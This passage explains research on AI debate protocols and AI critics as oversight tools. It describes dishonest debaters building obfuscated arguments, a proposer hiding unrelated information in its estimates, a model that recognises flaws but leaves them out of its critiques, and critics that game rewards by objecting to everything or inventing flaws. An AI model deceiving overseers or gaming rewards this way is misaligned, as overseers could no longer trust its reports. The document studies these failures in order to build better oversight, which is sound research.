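Halving works only if a claim keeps the same meaning throughout the debate. Suppose the proposer splits the ledger into payments "up to midsummer" and payments "from midsummer", and a $10,000 payment was made on midsummer's day. The proposer can then say that the payment belongs to whichever half the critic disputes. Each half's total is defensible on its own, but together they count the payment twice.

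Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran into this problem at OpenAI when they had people debate physics puzzles. One puzzle involved an iceberg with a large air bubble inside, floating in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg displaces more water, so the tub overflows. The ice displaces more water once the air has gone, but no more than the ice and air displaced together before. The debater could therefore use "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone when defending the claim that it displaces more water, and the ice with its air when defending the claim that the tub overflows. The honest debater struggled to explain this switch in the little space available.

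Their solution was cross-examination, in which a debater can question a separate copy of its opponent that has seen the debate only up to some earlier point, and can quote the answers to the judge. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes this as erasing the opponent's memory of the debate and asking it to commit to whether a statement is true or false.

In the ledger debate, the critic can ask a copy of the proposer which half includes midsummer's day. The copy isn't told which half the critic will dispute, so it can't choose the answer that would defend that half's total. If it answers that the day is in the first half, the critic disputes the second half, whose total is then $10,000 too high. If the proposer later gives a different answer, the critic can show the judge the contradiction.

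A developer can copy a language model debater as it was earlier in the debate by running the same model with the later messages removed. Human debaters can't be copied, so one workaround was for them to return to the earlier point in good faith, agree on the meaning, and replay the debate from there.

Cross-examination raises the theoretical reach of debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose proofs can take exponential time to check. Such a proof may be exponentially long, so the debaters can't write it out for the judge, but the critic can ask copies of a debater about any part of it. If the copies always give the same answers, the critic can check parts of the proof as if it were already written down. The copies must be unable to communicate, since otherwise they could agree to change their answers during the debate.

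### Doubly-efficient debate

A guarantee that requires the honest debater to follow 2²⁹⁹ steps is of little use for training real models. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) therefore presents protocols in which the honest debater needs only polynomial time and the judge needs far less. The protocols must let the honest debater win even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

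A task can be modeled as a procedure with T steps, some of which require human judgment. For example, a language model might draft a long contract, and people would have to judge whether each passage is sound. Having experts read the whole contract would be too expensive for a single training example. During training, the debaters predict these judgments from what they have learned about people, and only the judge consults people. The human time needed is therefore measured by the number of questions the judge asks.

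The simplest protocol assumes that people always give the same answer to the same question. The debaters halve the range of disputed steps each round, so after about log₂ T rounds, where T is the total number of steps, the judge checks just one. The judge still has to read a snapshot of the whole working memory in each round, and that snapshot may be long.

Cross-examination makes the protocol simpler. The proposer writes out all T steps, and the critic carries out the procedure itself and names one step that the proposer got wrong. The judge reads only that step and the earlier entries it depends on, and asks a person at most one question, whether the procedure checks a one-page contract or a thousand-page one. Each debater does work proportional to T log T, which is little more than the work of carrying out the procedure once.

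The critic needs no exceptional ability here, because it can find the error by redoing the proposer's work. For the same reason, the protocol works only when the proposer's full argument is short enough for another model to retrace. Li and colleagues point out that this can be restrictive. If a claim rests on 99 smaller claims, each of those rests on 99 more, and so on for five levels, there are about 9.5 billion claims at the bottom. The judge would still need only one human judgment, but the debaters would have to work through all the claims.

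### When people's judgments are uncertain

People disagree with one another, and the same person may answer differently on another day. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore treat each human judgment as random, with some probability of a "yes". Irving and colleagues had already seen that randomness lets a dishonest proposer choose a convenient outcome at every step. In a simulation with 20 coin flips, for example, the proposer could report heads every time. Each result is plausible on its own, but the chance of 20 heads in a row is about one in a million.

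Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate their solution with a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. One instruction is to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, which is a matter of judgment. For each study, the debate goes as follows:

1. The proposer estimates the probability that a person would call the study flawed, say 0.75.
2. The debaters choose a random number together. Each side supplies a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two and drop any whole part, so 0.62 and 0.55 give 0.17.
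3. If the result is no more than 0.75, the proposer records the study as flawed. Otherwise, it records the study as sound.
4. The critic can challenge the estimate, which ends the debate. The judge then puts the same question to many people. The proposer wins if the share who call the study flawed is close enough to 0.75, and the critic wins if it is not.

If the critic never challenges an estimate, the final step of the procedure determines the verdict.

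The joint random number stops the proposer from choosing convenient outcomes. As long as one side picks its number at random, the result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the other side does. Separate copies of the debaters pick the numbers, so neither side can adjust its number to suit the other's. The proposer can still skew its estimates slightly without losing a challenge, and *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that the proposer could use this freedom to convey information unrelated to the question.

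The guarantee assumes that the procedure, when carried out honestly, answers "yes" at least two-thirds of the time when "yes" is right and at most one-third of the time when it is wrong. An honest proposer with a true claim then wins at least 60% of debates, as does an honest critic facing a false claim. That is a narrow margin for one debate, but a judge who takes the majority verdict of 101 independent debates will be right about 98% of the time.

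### The cost of sensitivity to small errors

The work this protocol requires depends on how much small errors in the human judgments can change the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number K. If the probability of a "yes" in each human judgment shifts by at most δ, the probability that the whole procedure answers "yes" shifts by less than Kδ. If K is 5, shifts of at most one percentage point in the judgments move the final probability by less than five points.

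The number of human judgments the judge needs grows with K², and each debater's work grows with K²T log T. Ignoring constant factors, a procedure with 10,000 steps would need about 100 human judgments if K is 10. If K is 100, it would need about 10,000, one for each step, so debate would save nothing. The protocol is therefore useful only if K is well below the square root of T.

Li and colleagues use an example to show why sensitivity matters. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the 99 published papers on the subject support it. If the proposer says 66 papers support it, at least 17 of those must be misclassified for the conclusion to be wrong. If the proposer says 50 do, one misclassified paper is enough. When judgments are uncertain, a long procedure can be just as fragile, because many errors that are each too small to detect can add up to a wrong answer.

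The number of human ratings needed can be large even if it doesn't grow with T. When K is 1, the judge in the proof tests the disputed estimate to within about 0.17 percentage points, which takes roughly 20 million human ratings of a single step. The proof is meant to establish how the number of ratings grows, and a practical version could presumably use a much coarser test, though that would let larger errors through.

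The protocol also requires that the debaters can predict human judgments accurately and that people could, in principle, check the entire argument step by step. The proposer may devise its own plan for answering a question if it also gives a justification that people could check in this way. The protocol treats whatever people say on average as correct, so if most raters share a misconception about research methods, an honest debater has to predict the misconception to win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debate could still work when people are consistently wrong about some questions.

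### How many bits must the judge read?

Besides making human judgments, the judge has to read some of the transcript. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked out how little reading is enough. They define a problem's debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits, from the question and the transcript together, that a judge must inspect to reach the right verdict, with no limit on how much the debaters write.

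Their method applies to any problem that a circuit can solve, where a circuit is a network of simple logic gates that each combine two bits. The proposer writes down the output of every gate. The critic names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the critic's message, the output of that gate and its two inputs. Naming one gate out of s takes log₂ s bits, so the judge reads

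log₂ s + 3

bits in total. For a circuit with about a million gates, this comes to 23 bits.

Some problems in PSPACE may have no circuit of manageable size. For these, the debaters first hold an ordinary debate. The proposer then writes out, as a circuit, the computation the judge would use to reach a verdict from the transcript. The critic points to an error in the circuit, and the judge checks one gate. Because the original judge runs in polynomial time, the circuit has polynomial size, and the number of bits the judge reads grows only with log n, where n is the length of the question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the problems a judge can settle by reading so few bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which slightly extends PSPACE by also giving the algorithm a fixed hint for each question length.

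No protocol can do much better. A judge can decide where to look next based on what it has already read, but a judge who reads 19 bits has at most 524,287 locations it could ever look at. If a question is a million bits long and every bit can affect the answer, some of those bits would never influence the verdict, so the judge must read at least 20. Choosing locations at random barely helps, since a judge who is allowed to be wrong a third of the time still needs to read about 17.

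A judge needs at least about 20 queries for a million-bit input. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that about 20 are enough, however complex the problem. But under their method, the judge reads about 43 bits if the circuit has a trillion gates, which is still very little.

The theorem again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and it counts bits regardless of how hard they are to judge. Checking a logic gate is trivial, while deciding whether a study is flawed may take an expert an afternoon. The method for PSPACE also requires the debaters to know the judge's decision procedure gate by gate. Nobody has that description for a human judge, and the researchers list judges with hidden workings, including large language models, as an open problem.

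## What if the honest side cannot find the flaw?

The ledger debate works because the critic can add up each half and see which total is wrong. The critic can't always locate the error in a false argument this way. Suppose a proposer claims that a 617-digit number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A standard test quickly shows that the number isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and no known algorithm can feasibly find them on ordinary computers.

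The proposer splits the possible factors, up to the square root of the number, into two ranges and claims that neither contains a factor. Both debaters know from the test that one of these claims is false, but neither knows which. The critic has to guess, and after each guess the proposer splits the chosen range again. One wrong guess leaves the debate in a range with no factor, where everything else the proposer says is true. Narrowing the range to a single number takes about a thousand splits, so the critic has almost no chance of guessing right every time.

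Barnes and Christiano named this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020). They used the factoring example only as an illustration. In practice, an honest debater could probably explain to the judge that factoring is hard, so the critic's failure to find a factor proves little. They were more worried by the arguments that came up when people debated physics puzzles, because those arguments didn't look suspicious to the judge.

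The recipe for such arguments is simplest in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, a dishonest debater picks a related claim A that is about 50% likely to be true, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, the false one is "if A, then F", because F is false. If A is false, the false one is A itself, since logicians count an "if" statement as true when its condition is false. The debater then defends each statement in the same way, with a new claim in place of A. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

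Barnes and Christiano believed they could build such an argument for every physics question they were studying. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

### Why the judge can't reject every such argument

A judge that refused to accept any long argument that a single mistake would ruin would also reject sound arguments for many true conclusions. Suppose an honest debater defends a true claim in 1,024 correct steps, all of them necessary. Its opponent says that there must be a mistake somewhere but that it can't tell where. An honest critic facing an obfuscated argument would say the same thing. As in the ledger, a few random checks would rarely find the one false step in the obfuscated argument, so the judge usually couldn't tell it from the honest one.

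The honest arguments about physics were also long. Barnes and Christiano published two with about 30 steps each, and less than half of each argument was written out. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a single step to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

The honest debater would be safe if it could convince the judge that its opponent would have found any mistake. Often it can't, because experts don't know everything through step-by-step reasoning. A physicist may trust an approach because it has worked on many similar problems, and that experience is hard to turn into steps a layperson can check. A model that has learned shortcuts from its training data has the same difficulty.

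Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for errors, or robust enough that it fails only when many steps are wrong. Under that restriction, debate reaches only the complexity class MA, which contains problems with proofs that a randomised algorithm can check in polynomial time. MA is probably much smaller than PSPACE. Doubly-efficient debate accepts this limit by having the proposer write out every step.

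*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explores a way to expose a bluffing proposer. In the factoring example, the critic multiplies two primes it has chosen and asks a fresh copy of the proposer which ranges contain a factor of the product. Because the critic chose the primes, it can show when the copy's answer is wrong. If the copy instead says it can't answer, the judge has reason to doubt the proposer's claims about the original number.

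This works only if the critic can produce solved problems that look like the ones in the debate. For some cryptographic puzzles, even producing one puzzle together with its solution is infeasible.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* shifts the burden of finding an error. The proposer, now called the prover, still breaks its claim into subclaims. Its opponent, the estimator, only has to say how likely the subclaims are to be true. The prover must then show where those estimates are wrong. A debate goes as follows:

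1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the claim is true. The prover receives a small reward to the extent that the estimator agrees with its answer.
2. The prover breaks the claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives a joint probability for them. For example, it can say that each of 100 subclaims is 99% likely to be true and that exactly one of them is false.
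3. The prover says whether the estimator's earlier probability for the whole claim was too high or too low. It gains if the new estimates imply a change in that direction and loses if they imply the opposite.
4. The prover picks one subclaim, and the debaters repeat the process with it.
5. At the last level, a person judges the chosen subclaim. If the prover said that the estimate p was too low, it receives v − p, where v is 1 if the subclaim is true and 0 if it is false. If the prover said that p was too high, it receives p − v.

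The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Suppose the prover defends a false claim with 100 necessary steps, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives the claim a probability of 0% and each step 99%, which is consistent because the estimator is certain that one step is false.

The prover can pick a step and say that the estimator's 99% probability for it is too low. It gains 0.01 if the step is true, which happens 99% of the time, and loses 0.99 if the step is false. On average the prover gains nothing, so the estimator defeats the argument without finding the flaw.

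### Why the prover needs a stable argument

A dishonest estimator can use the same numbers against a true argument. Suppose all 100 steps are true, and the estimator again gives the whole claim 0% and each step 99%. The honest prover knows that every step's estimate is too low, but only by one percentage point, so it can win very little by pointing this out.

The protocol therefore works for true claims only if the prover can find a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion's probability of being wrong is always at most ρ times the highest probability of error in any subclaim. An argument with 100 necessary steps has a ρ of 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step can make the conclusion certain to be wrong. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most of them do has a ρ of 4, because reversing the majority would take errors in a quarter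 of the favourable studies.

The designers set a maximum ρ, and the rewards grow by that factor each round. Suppose the maximum is 4 and the debate has only one split. An estimator that agrees with a true claim gives the prover 1/16 at the start. If it denies the claim about the drug, it keeps that 1/16, but it has to underestimate at least one favourable study by about 1/4. The prover picks that study and wins about 1/4 in the final round, so the estimator loses more by lying than it gains. With 100 necessary steps, it loses only 1/100 by lying, which is less than it gains.

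The protocol therefore rejects some true arguments, but its protection against false ones doesn't depend on stability. The prover needs only one stable argument for a true answer, and training would reward finding one. Mathematical proofs are often unstable because one wrong step can invalidate them. The paper suggests that debaters could write the mathematical parts as computer-checked proofs and debate the rest.

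An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem. That version defined stability using conditional probabilities, the chance of each subclaim given the others. Chen, Li and Xun found the error and joined the original authors on the corrected version of July 2026, which uses each subclaim's overall probability instead.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee against a dishonest prover holds on average across questions. The prover may still gain from a false answer to a particular question, and the judge can't tell from the payoff of one debate who was right. The proof shows that for any prover, some estimator can give probabilities that the prover can't, on average, tell from the truth. It constructs this estimator by repeatedly finding a way for the prover to gain and adjusting the estimates to remove it. The adjustments use the true answers, so the proof shows that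 a suitable estimator exists, but nobody could build it this way for hard questions.

The proof also limits how many subclaims the prover can use at once. Its bound on the estimator's computation grows with 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

Because the right estimates depend on how the prover behaves, the theorem uses a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator then chooses its best response. If the prover can find stable arguments for nearly all questions and knows the answers to their subclaims, it answers nearly all questions correctly in every such equilibrium. To approximate this equilibrium in training, the paper recommends updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover, so that the prover would be rewarded against an opponent that had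 already adapted to it.

### Random checks

The protocol Li and colleagues published in October 2026 doesn't need estimates fitted to a particular prover. The critic can win outright by showing that the argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, it picks one of the proposer's subclaims at random, and the debate continues on that one.

In the earlier example of a majority vote among 99 papers, a proposer that cites 66 papers for a false claim must be wrong about at least 17 of them. A critic that doesn't know which ones are misreported can pick one of the 66 at random and have about a one-in-four chance of choosing a misreported paper. Over ten independent debates, the critic would catch at least one about 95% of the time.

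If the proposer cites just 50 papers and makes a decisive mistake about one of them, checking one paper at random would find the mistake only 2% of the time. The critic can therefore win by showing that the argument is too sensitive to a single mistake, even if the proposer is right about all 50 papers.

Some subclaims may matter more than others, so the critic can check them with unequal probabilities. It chooses the probabilities that maximize its guaranteed chance of checking a wrong subclaim if the conclusion is false. That chance is 1/ρ, where ρ is a measure from complexity theory called fractional block sensitivity. Li and colleagues show that ρ also measures stability in prover-estimator debate.

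When an argument has d levels, the critic has to land on an error at every level. It does so with a probability of at least

1/ρᵈ.

The debaters therefore need to repeat the debate roughly ρᵈ times, or ρᵈ log n times to be almost certain of catching a false answer, where n is the length of the question. Checking everything would mean examining qᵈ claims, which came to 9.5 billion in the earlier example with five levels. If ρ is 4 in that example, about 3,000 debates would catch a false answer 95% of the time.

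With so many debates, even rare mistakes by the judge matter. If the judge wrongly rejected one true subclaim in a thousand, an honest proposer would have only about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 debates without a loss.

With a perfect judge and a stable argument, an honest proposer wins every debate, whatever the critic does. The critic's method of checking also works no matter how the proposer cheats. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy for both debaters on every question, a stronger result than a Stackelberg equilibrium. Li and colleagues expect this property to make training more stable, but they did not train any models.

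### A limit on better rules

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better on such arguments if human judgment is a black box. This means that the only way to learn what people would say about a claim is to look up the answer for that particular claim. If every level of an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, then reaching the right verdict with a probability of 1 − ε takes at least

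(1 − 2ε)ρᵈ

look-ups. For a ρ of 4, five levels and a 5% chance of error, this comes to about 920. With far fewer look-ups, some set of errors could reverse the conclusion and probably go unnoticed. The count includes the critic's look-ups as well as the judge's. Doubly-efficient debate can therefore leave the judge with a single question without escaping the limit, since the debaters do the rest of the checking.

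Changing only the rules for turns or payoffs won't get around this limit. Debaters could still find less sensitive arguments for the same conclusions. If they can't, researchers need to relax the black-box assumption, for example by using patterns that connect one human judgment to others. In a protocol by Chen and colleagues, the verifier needs to look up only one answer if all the answers fit a low-degree polynomial, a type of formula in which each answer constrains many others. However, the protocol protects only against provers with limited computing power, and nobody has shown that human judgment follows such a pattern.

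### Can debaters learn to play well?

Even if honesty is the best strategy, debaters may not learn it in training. In November 2026, Lechner and colleagues studied debaters that didn't know in advance how the judge decides. The debaters faced a series of questions and saw the judge's verdicts but never the true answers. The researchers counted how often the proposer answered wrongly.

In one example, a question has two possible answers, and the proposer can choose between two arguments. The strong argument makes the judge choose the right answer whatever the critic replies, while the weak one leaves the verdict to the critic's reply. Suppose the proposer starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument, and the critic's reply happens to support that answer. The proposer wins, so it has no reason to change and can keep giving the wrong answer forever.

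A critic that minimises its worst-case losses could play this way, because in the worst case the proposer always uses the strong argument and every critic loses every round, whatever it replies. Lechner and colleagues suggest counting only the losses that the critic could have avoided. Under this measure, the best critic always argues against the proposer's answer, and the proposer makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average.

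Changing the objective doesn't always help. In another example, competing debaters with this improved objective can still be wrong half the time, while debaters that cooperate to find the truth make at most one mistake.

Wrong verdicts can also cause many extra mistakes. If cooperating debaters would make at most d mistakes with a perfect judge, then for some problems k wrong verdicts raise the number to the order of k × d. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answers, k wrong labels add only a little more than k mistakes in the long run. Lechner and colleagues built their examples to prove what can go wrong, so the examples don't show how often this would happen with language models.

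### A test with language models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models in prover-estimator debate. The models debated multiple-choice questions about passages often thousands of words long. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct. The prover split this claim into subclaims, the estimator gave a probability for each, and the prover chose one to pursue. Two larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, judged the final subclaims by majority vote over several checks.

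The prover and estimator started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about one billion parameters. After each batch of debates, the researchers trained the estimator to reduce the squared difference between its probabilities and the larger models' verdicts. Every fifth batch, they also trained the prover by reinforcement learning. They rewarded it for finding subclaims where the estimator was wrong and for breaking claims down in ways that led to correct final answers. These rewards differ from those in the theory, where the estimator loses what the prover gains.

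Neither model clearly improved in up to 100 rounds of training. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The prover barely changed from the original model. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did little better, and the largest took four days to train for 120 rounds. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter version, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator's probabilities stayed near 50%.

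Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and how reinforcement learning changes a model. Poor subclaims led to unreliable verdicts, which made it harder for the estimator to learn good probabilities. The prover then got little useful feedback on how to improve.

The experiment doesn't establish the researchers' claim that this failure is structural and not just a matter of scale. The models were small, the debates were short, and the prover hardly changed, so the results can't show where its incentives would eventually lead. The researchers also didn't test whether the protocol catches obfuscated arguments. They recommend first making the final verdicts reliable and training the estimator separately, then trying the protocol on long arguments with deliberately hidden flaws.

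## How good are AI critics at finding real errors?

Most debate protocols need a critic that can find real errors. Researchers can test this skill without a full debate by having a model list an output's flaws for a person or another model to use.

A critic that objected to every line would miss no errors, so researchers use several measures. Recall is the share of known errors that the critic reports. Invented errors are complaints about things that aren't wrong, and nitpicks are complaints that are true but too minor to matter. Usefulness is how much the critique helps its reader, usually as rated by people or another model.

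An AI critic's comments can be rated mostly useful even when it misses most real errors. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 174 changes to open-source software, each of which had introduced a known bug. The best systems, which used models from the GPT-5 generation, found about a third of the bugs. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found only 8.1%, yet AI judges rated 78.0% of its comments useful. Sensible suggestions about style also count as useful, so a team that relied on this rating could badly overestimate how many bugs the tool was catching.

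### Critiques of summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to criticise summaries by imitating critiques that people had written. They then asked people to list as many flaws as they could in summaries of long passages. People given eight of the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than those working alone.

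A longer list could mean that people had accepted bad suggestions, so the researchers paid writers to produce misleading summaries, each with a hidden flaw. People found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without it. The writers judged 71% of the critiques valid when people had help and 73% when they didn't, so the extra critiques were about as sound as the rest. But the task was fairly easy, taking people about ten minutes at most, so the experiment shows little about work that people can't check alone.

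Saunders and colleagues also found signs that a model can recognise a flaw without reporting it. They had a model write two summaries and compared two ways of choosing the better one. The first used the model's own estimate of how likely each summary was to contain a flaw. The second used people's judgments of how serious the model's critiques were. Choosing by the model's estimates gave better summaries, which suggests that the critiques left out some of what the model had recognised. The gap remained in larger models.

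Among the other tasks tested, a logic puzzle showed the same gap, but critiques did better than the estimates on addition and reading comprehension. The estimates may partly reflect surface cues, such as a writing style common in flawed summaries. But if a model recognises a specific flaw and doesn't mention it, that defeats the purpose of debate, because a judge can only act on what the critic says.

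### CriticGPT

Two years later, OpenAI trained a critic called CriticGPT to review code written by ChatGPT (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). The researchers needed known errors, so they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one as if they had found it in a review. The contractors also had to check that an existing AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though OpenAI did not strictly enforce this rule.

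The contractors then compared several critiques of the altered code. They rated whether each one caught the inserted bug, whether it covered all the serious problems, and whether it contained invented bugs or nitpicks. They also gave each critique an overall rating. OpenAI trained CriticGPT through RLHF, using predicted overall ratings as the reward.

Contractors preferred model-written critiques to human reviewers' critiques in over 80% of comparisons on inserted bugs and 63% on ChatGPT's own errors. CriticGPT also caught many more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers, who had a median of five years' Python experience and typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. ChatGPT's own errors are closer to what a critic would face in practice, but they were probably easier for people to spot, because people had already found all of them once.

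Critiques that made more claims caught more bugs, but they also invented more. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance without retraining the critic. They generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

predicted rating + b × number of passages criticised,

where b is a bonus for covering more of the code. Suppose a short critique has a predicted rating of 3 and criticises two passages, while a longer one has a rating of 2 and criticises five. If b is 0.2, the short critique wins by 3.4 to 3.0. If b is 0.5, the longer one wins by 4.5 to 4.0. The researchers did not know which balance would be best for collecting training data.

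People who edited CriticGPT's critiques wrote reviews about as complete as CriticGPT's own, with fewer nitpicks and invented bugs. People working alone invented the fewest bugs but missed more of the serious problems.

OpenAI also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a human reviewer had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second reviewers without a critique did so for only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison is biased in CriticGPT's favour, because the 24% covers only answers it had singled out, and because a critique can lead a reviewer to see a problem that isn't there. McAleese and colleagues did not test whether training on better reviews would produce a better model.

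### How the reward shapes the critique

CriticGPT's reward depends on what readers think of its critiques, and a reader may approve of an obscure complaint that they can't check. The inserted bugs reduced this problem, since the contractors knew of at least one real flaw to look for. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse. McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because contractors agreed less about which critiques were better.

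A developer can instead reward the critic for reaching the right verdict. *ProofVerifier* (2026) trains models to check mathematical proofs this way. The model writes a long analysis, but its reward depends only on whether it correctly labels the proof as right or wrong, so it has no direct incentive to describe the flaw accurately.

Another approach is to reward critiques that lead to better answers. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried this on school mathematics problems, where one model revised its answers after reading a critic's comments. In one version, the critic received a reward of 1 when a wrong answer became right, 0.2 when a right answer stayed right, and 0 otherwise.

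Suppose half the answers are right and the critic can't tell which. If it objects to all of them, the other model might fix half of the wrong answers and spoil half of the right ones. The critic's average reward would then be 0.30, compared with 0.10 if it approved everything. Half of the final answers are right in both cases, so objecting to everything triples the critic's reward without improving overall accuracy.

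In the experiments, this reward did make the critic too aggressive, while rewarding it only for the correctness of the revised answer made it too timid. Xi and colleagues got better results by first rewarding correct verdicts, then rewarding correct revisions as well. *ReCrit* (2026) addresses the same problem by giving its largest reward for correcting a wrong answer and its largest penalty for changing a right one to a wrong one.

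Rewards for correct verdicts and revisions work only if the developer can tell which answers are right. *ExecuCritic* (2026) bases the critic's reward on the results of running code, so every training problem needs a working test. Its developers saw no reward hacking, but much of the work that people find hardest to check has no such tests.

### Checking the critic's claims

At the Chinese company DeepSeek, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, added a second check on the critique itself. Their critic, which they call a verifier, lists the flaws in a proof and then scores it. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound proof with minor errors or missing details gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw gets 0. At first, the verifier's reward was

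1 − |s′ − s|,

where s′ is its score and s is the score that human experts gave. A verifier that correctly gave a bad proof 0 received the full reward even if it had invented the flaw.

To prevent this, experts rated a sample of the verifier's critiques, and DeepSeek used the ratings to train a second model, called a meta-verifier. It checks whether the reported flaws exist and whether they justify the score, then rates the critique's quality, m, as 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier's reward became

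(1 − |s′ − s|) × m,

so a correct score backed only by invented flaws could now earn nothing. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) uses a similar check to measure critics, asking a second model whether the text of the proof supports each claimed error.

The meta-verifier's extra check raised the average quality of the verifier's critiques from 0.85 to 0.96 without changing the accuracy of the verifier's scores. But the meta-verifier supplied both the reward and the quality ratings, so part of the improvement may come from critiques written to get high ratings from it. It also checks only the flaws that the verifier reports, so a critique that finds one fatal error and overlooks two others could still earn the full reward.

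DeepSeek also used these checks to label new proofs without human help. The verifier reads each proof several times, and the meta-verifier checks every critique that reports a flaw. The proof gets the lowest score any critique gave it if enough of the critiques with that score hold up. If the checks confirm no flaws, the proof is labeled correct, and unclear cases go to an expert or are thrown out. If every reading misses a flaw, the proof therefore enters the training data labeled as correct.

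DeepSeek also rewarded the model that writes the proofs for reporting its own mistakes. The model had tended to rate its proofs as correct even when the verifier easily found flaws, so DeepSeek had it assess each proof it wrote. Its reward was 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times the quality of the assessment. A fatally flawed proof gets a reward of 0 if the model rates it as perfect, but 0.24 if the model scores it 0 and correctly explains the flaw. A correct proof with an accurate assessment gets 1.

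On the hardest competition problems, the model kept revising its proofs until one passed 64 checks or it reached a limit on revisions. Human experts judged that it had fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and they gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. Repeated checks help when each check has some chance of detecting a flaw, but not when the model can't detect it. If that chance were 5% and the checks were independent, 64 checks would catch the flaw about 96% of the time.

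### Critics in developers' own work

By December 2025, OpenAI had a trained critic reviewing every proposed change to its own code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they accepted some missed bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because engineers stop using a noisy tool. They want each comment to have a high value of

p × S − V − (1 − p) × F.

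A critic's comment about a bug saves pS − V − (1 − p)F minutes on average, where p is the probability that the comment is correct, S is the time saved by catching the bug, V is the time spent checking the comment, and F is the extra time lost to a false alarm. Suppose a bug would waste 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 20. A comment that is 50% likely to be correct then saves 10 minutes on average, while one that is 30% likely to be correct wastes 6.

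OpenAI makes the opposite trade-off for critics that supply rewards during training, accepting more false alarms to catch more mistakes. Trębacz and colleagues warn against using the same critic for both jobs. For example, a coding model trained to satisfy an oversensitive critic might learn to write overly cautious code.

OpenAI's engineers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the critic's comments. When OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had written all of the code, the figure was 46%. The same underlying model writes and reviews this code, so neither figure would reflect mistakes that the model can't detect in either role.

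Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, published in March 2026, describes a system in which several AI agents look for bugs and then check the findings to remove false alarms. The share of Anthropic's code changes that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. Engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect, though they may have ignored some false alarms without marking them.

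Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that automated review of every code change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the claude.ai website. AI critics also find serious flaws that nobody had reported. In the first weeks of a project to secure important software, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities of high or critical severity.

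### How far detection reaches

AI reviewers improved quickly during 2026. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested them on 1,000 changes to open-source software, each containing a bug that people had found and fixed. The top five comments from the best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the bugs, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from about five months earlier.

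Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the changes were accepted. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs the reviewers had caught and 64.2% of the bugs that people discovered only later. Together, the reviewers and Opus 5 caught 82.1% of all the bugs. But Yang and colleagues did not measure false alarms, and Opus 5 made about six comments per change.

Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, used a harder test. AI auditors read short programs that had all passed a set of visible tests, but some were defective and failed hidden tests. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 10.7% of the defective programs in a single reading. Over eight readings, it flagged 30.0% of them at least once, along with 16.0% of the correct programs. If 100 programs in a batch of 1,000 were defective, over eight readings it would flag 30 of them and 144 of the 900 correct programs.

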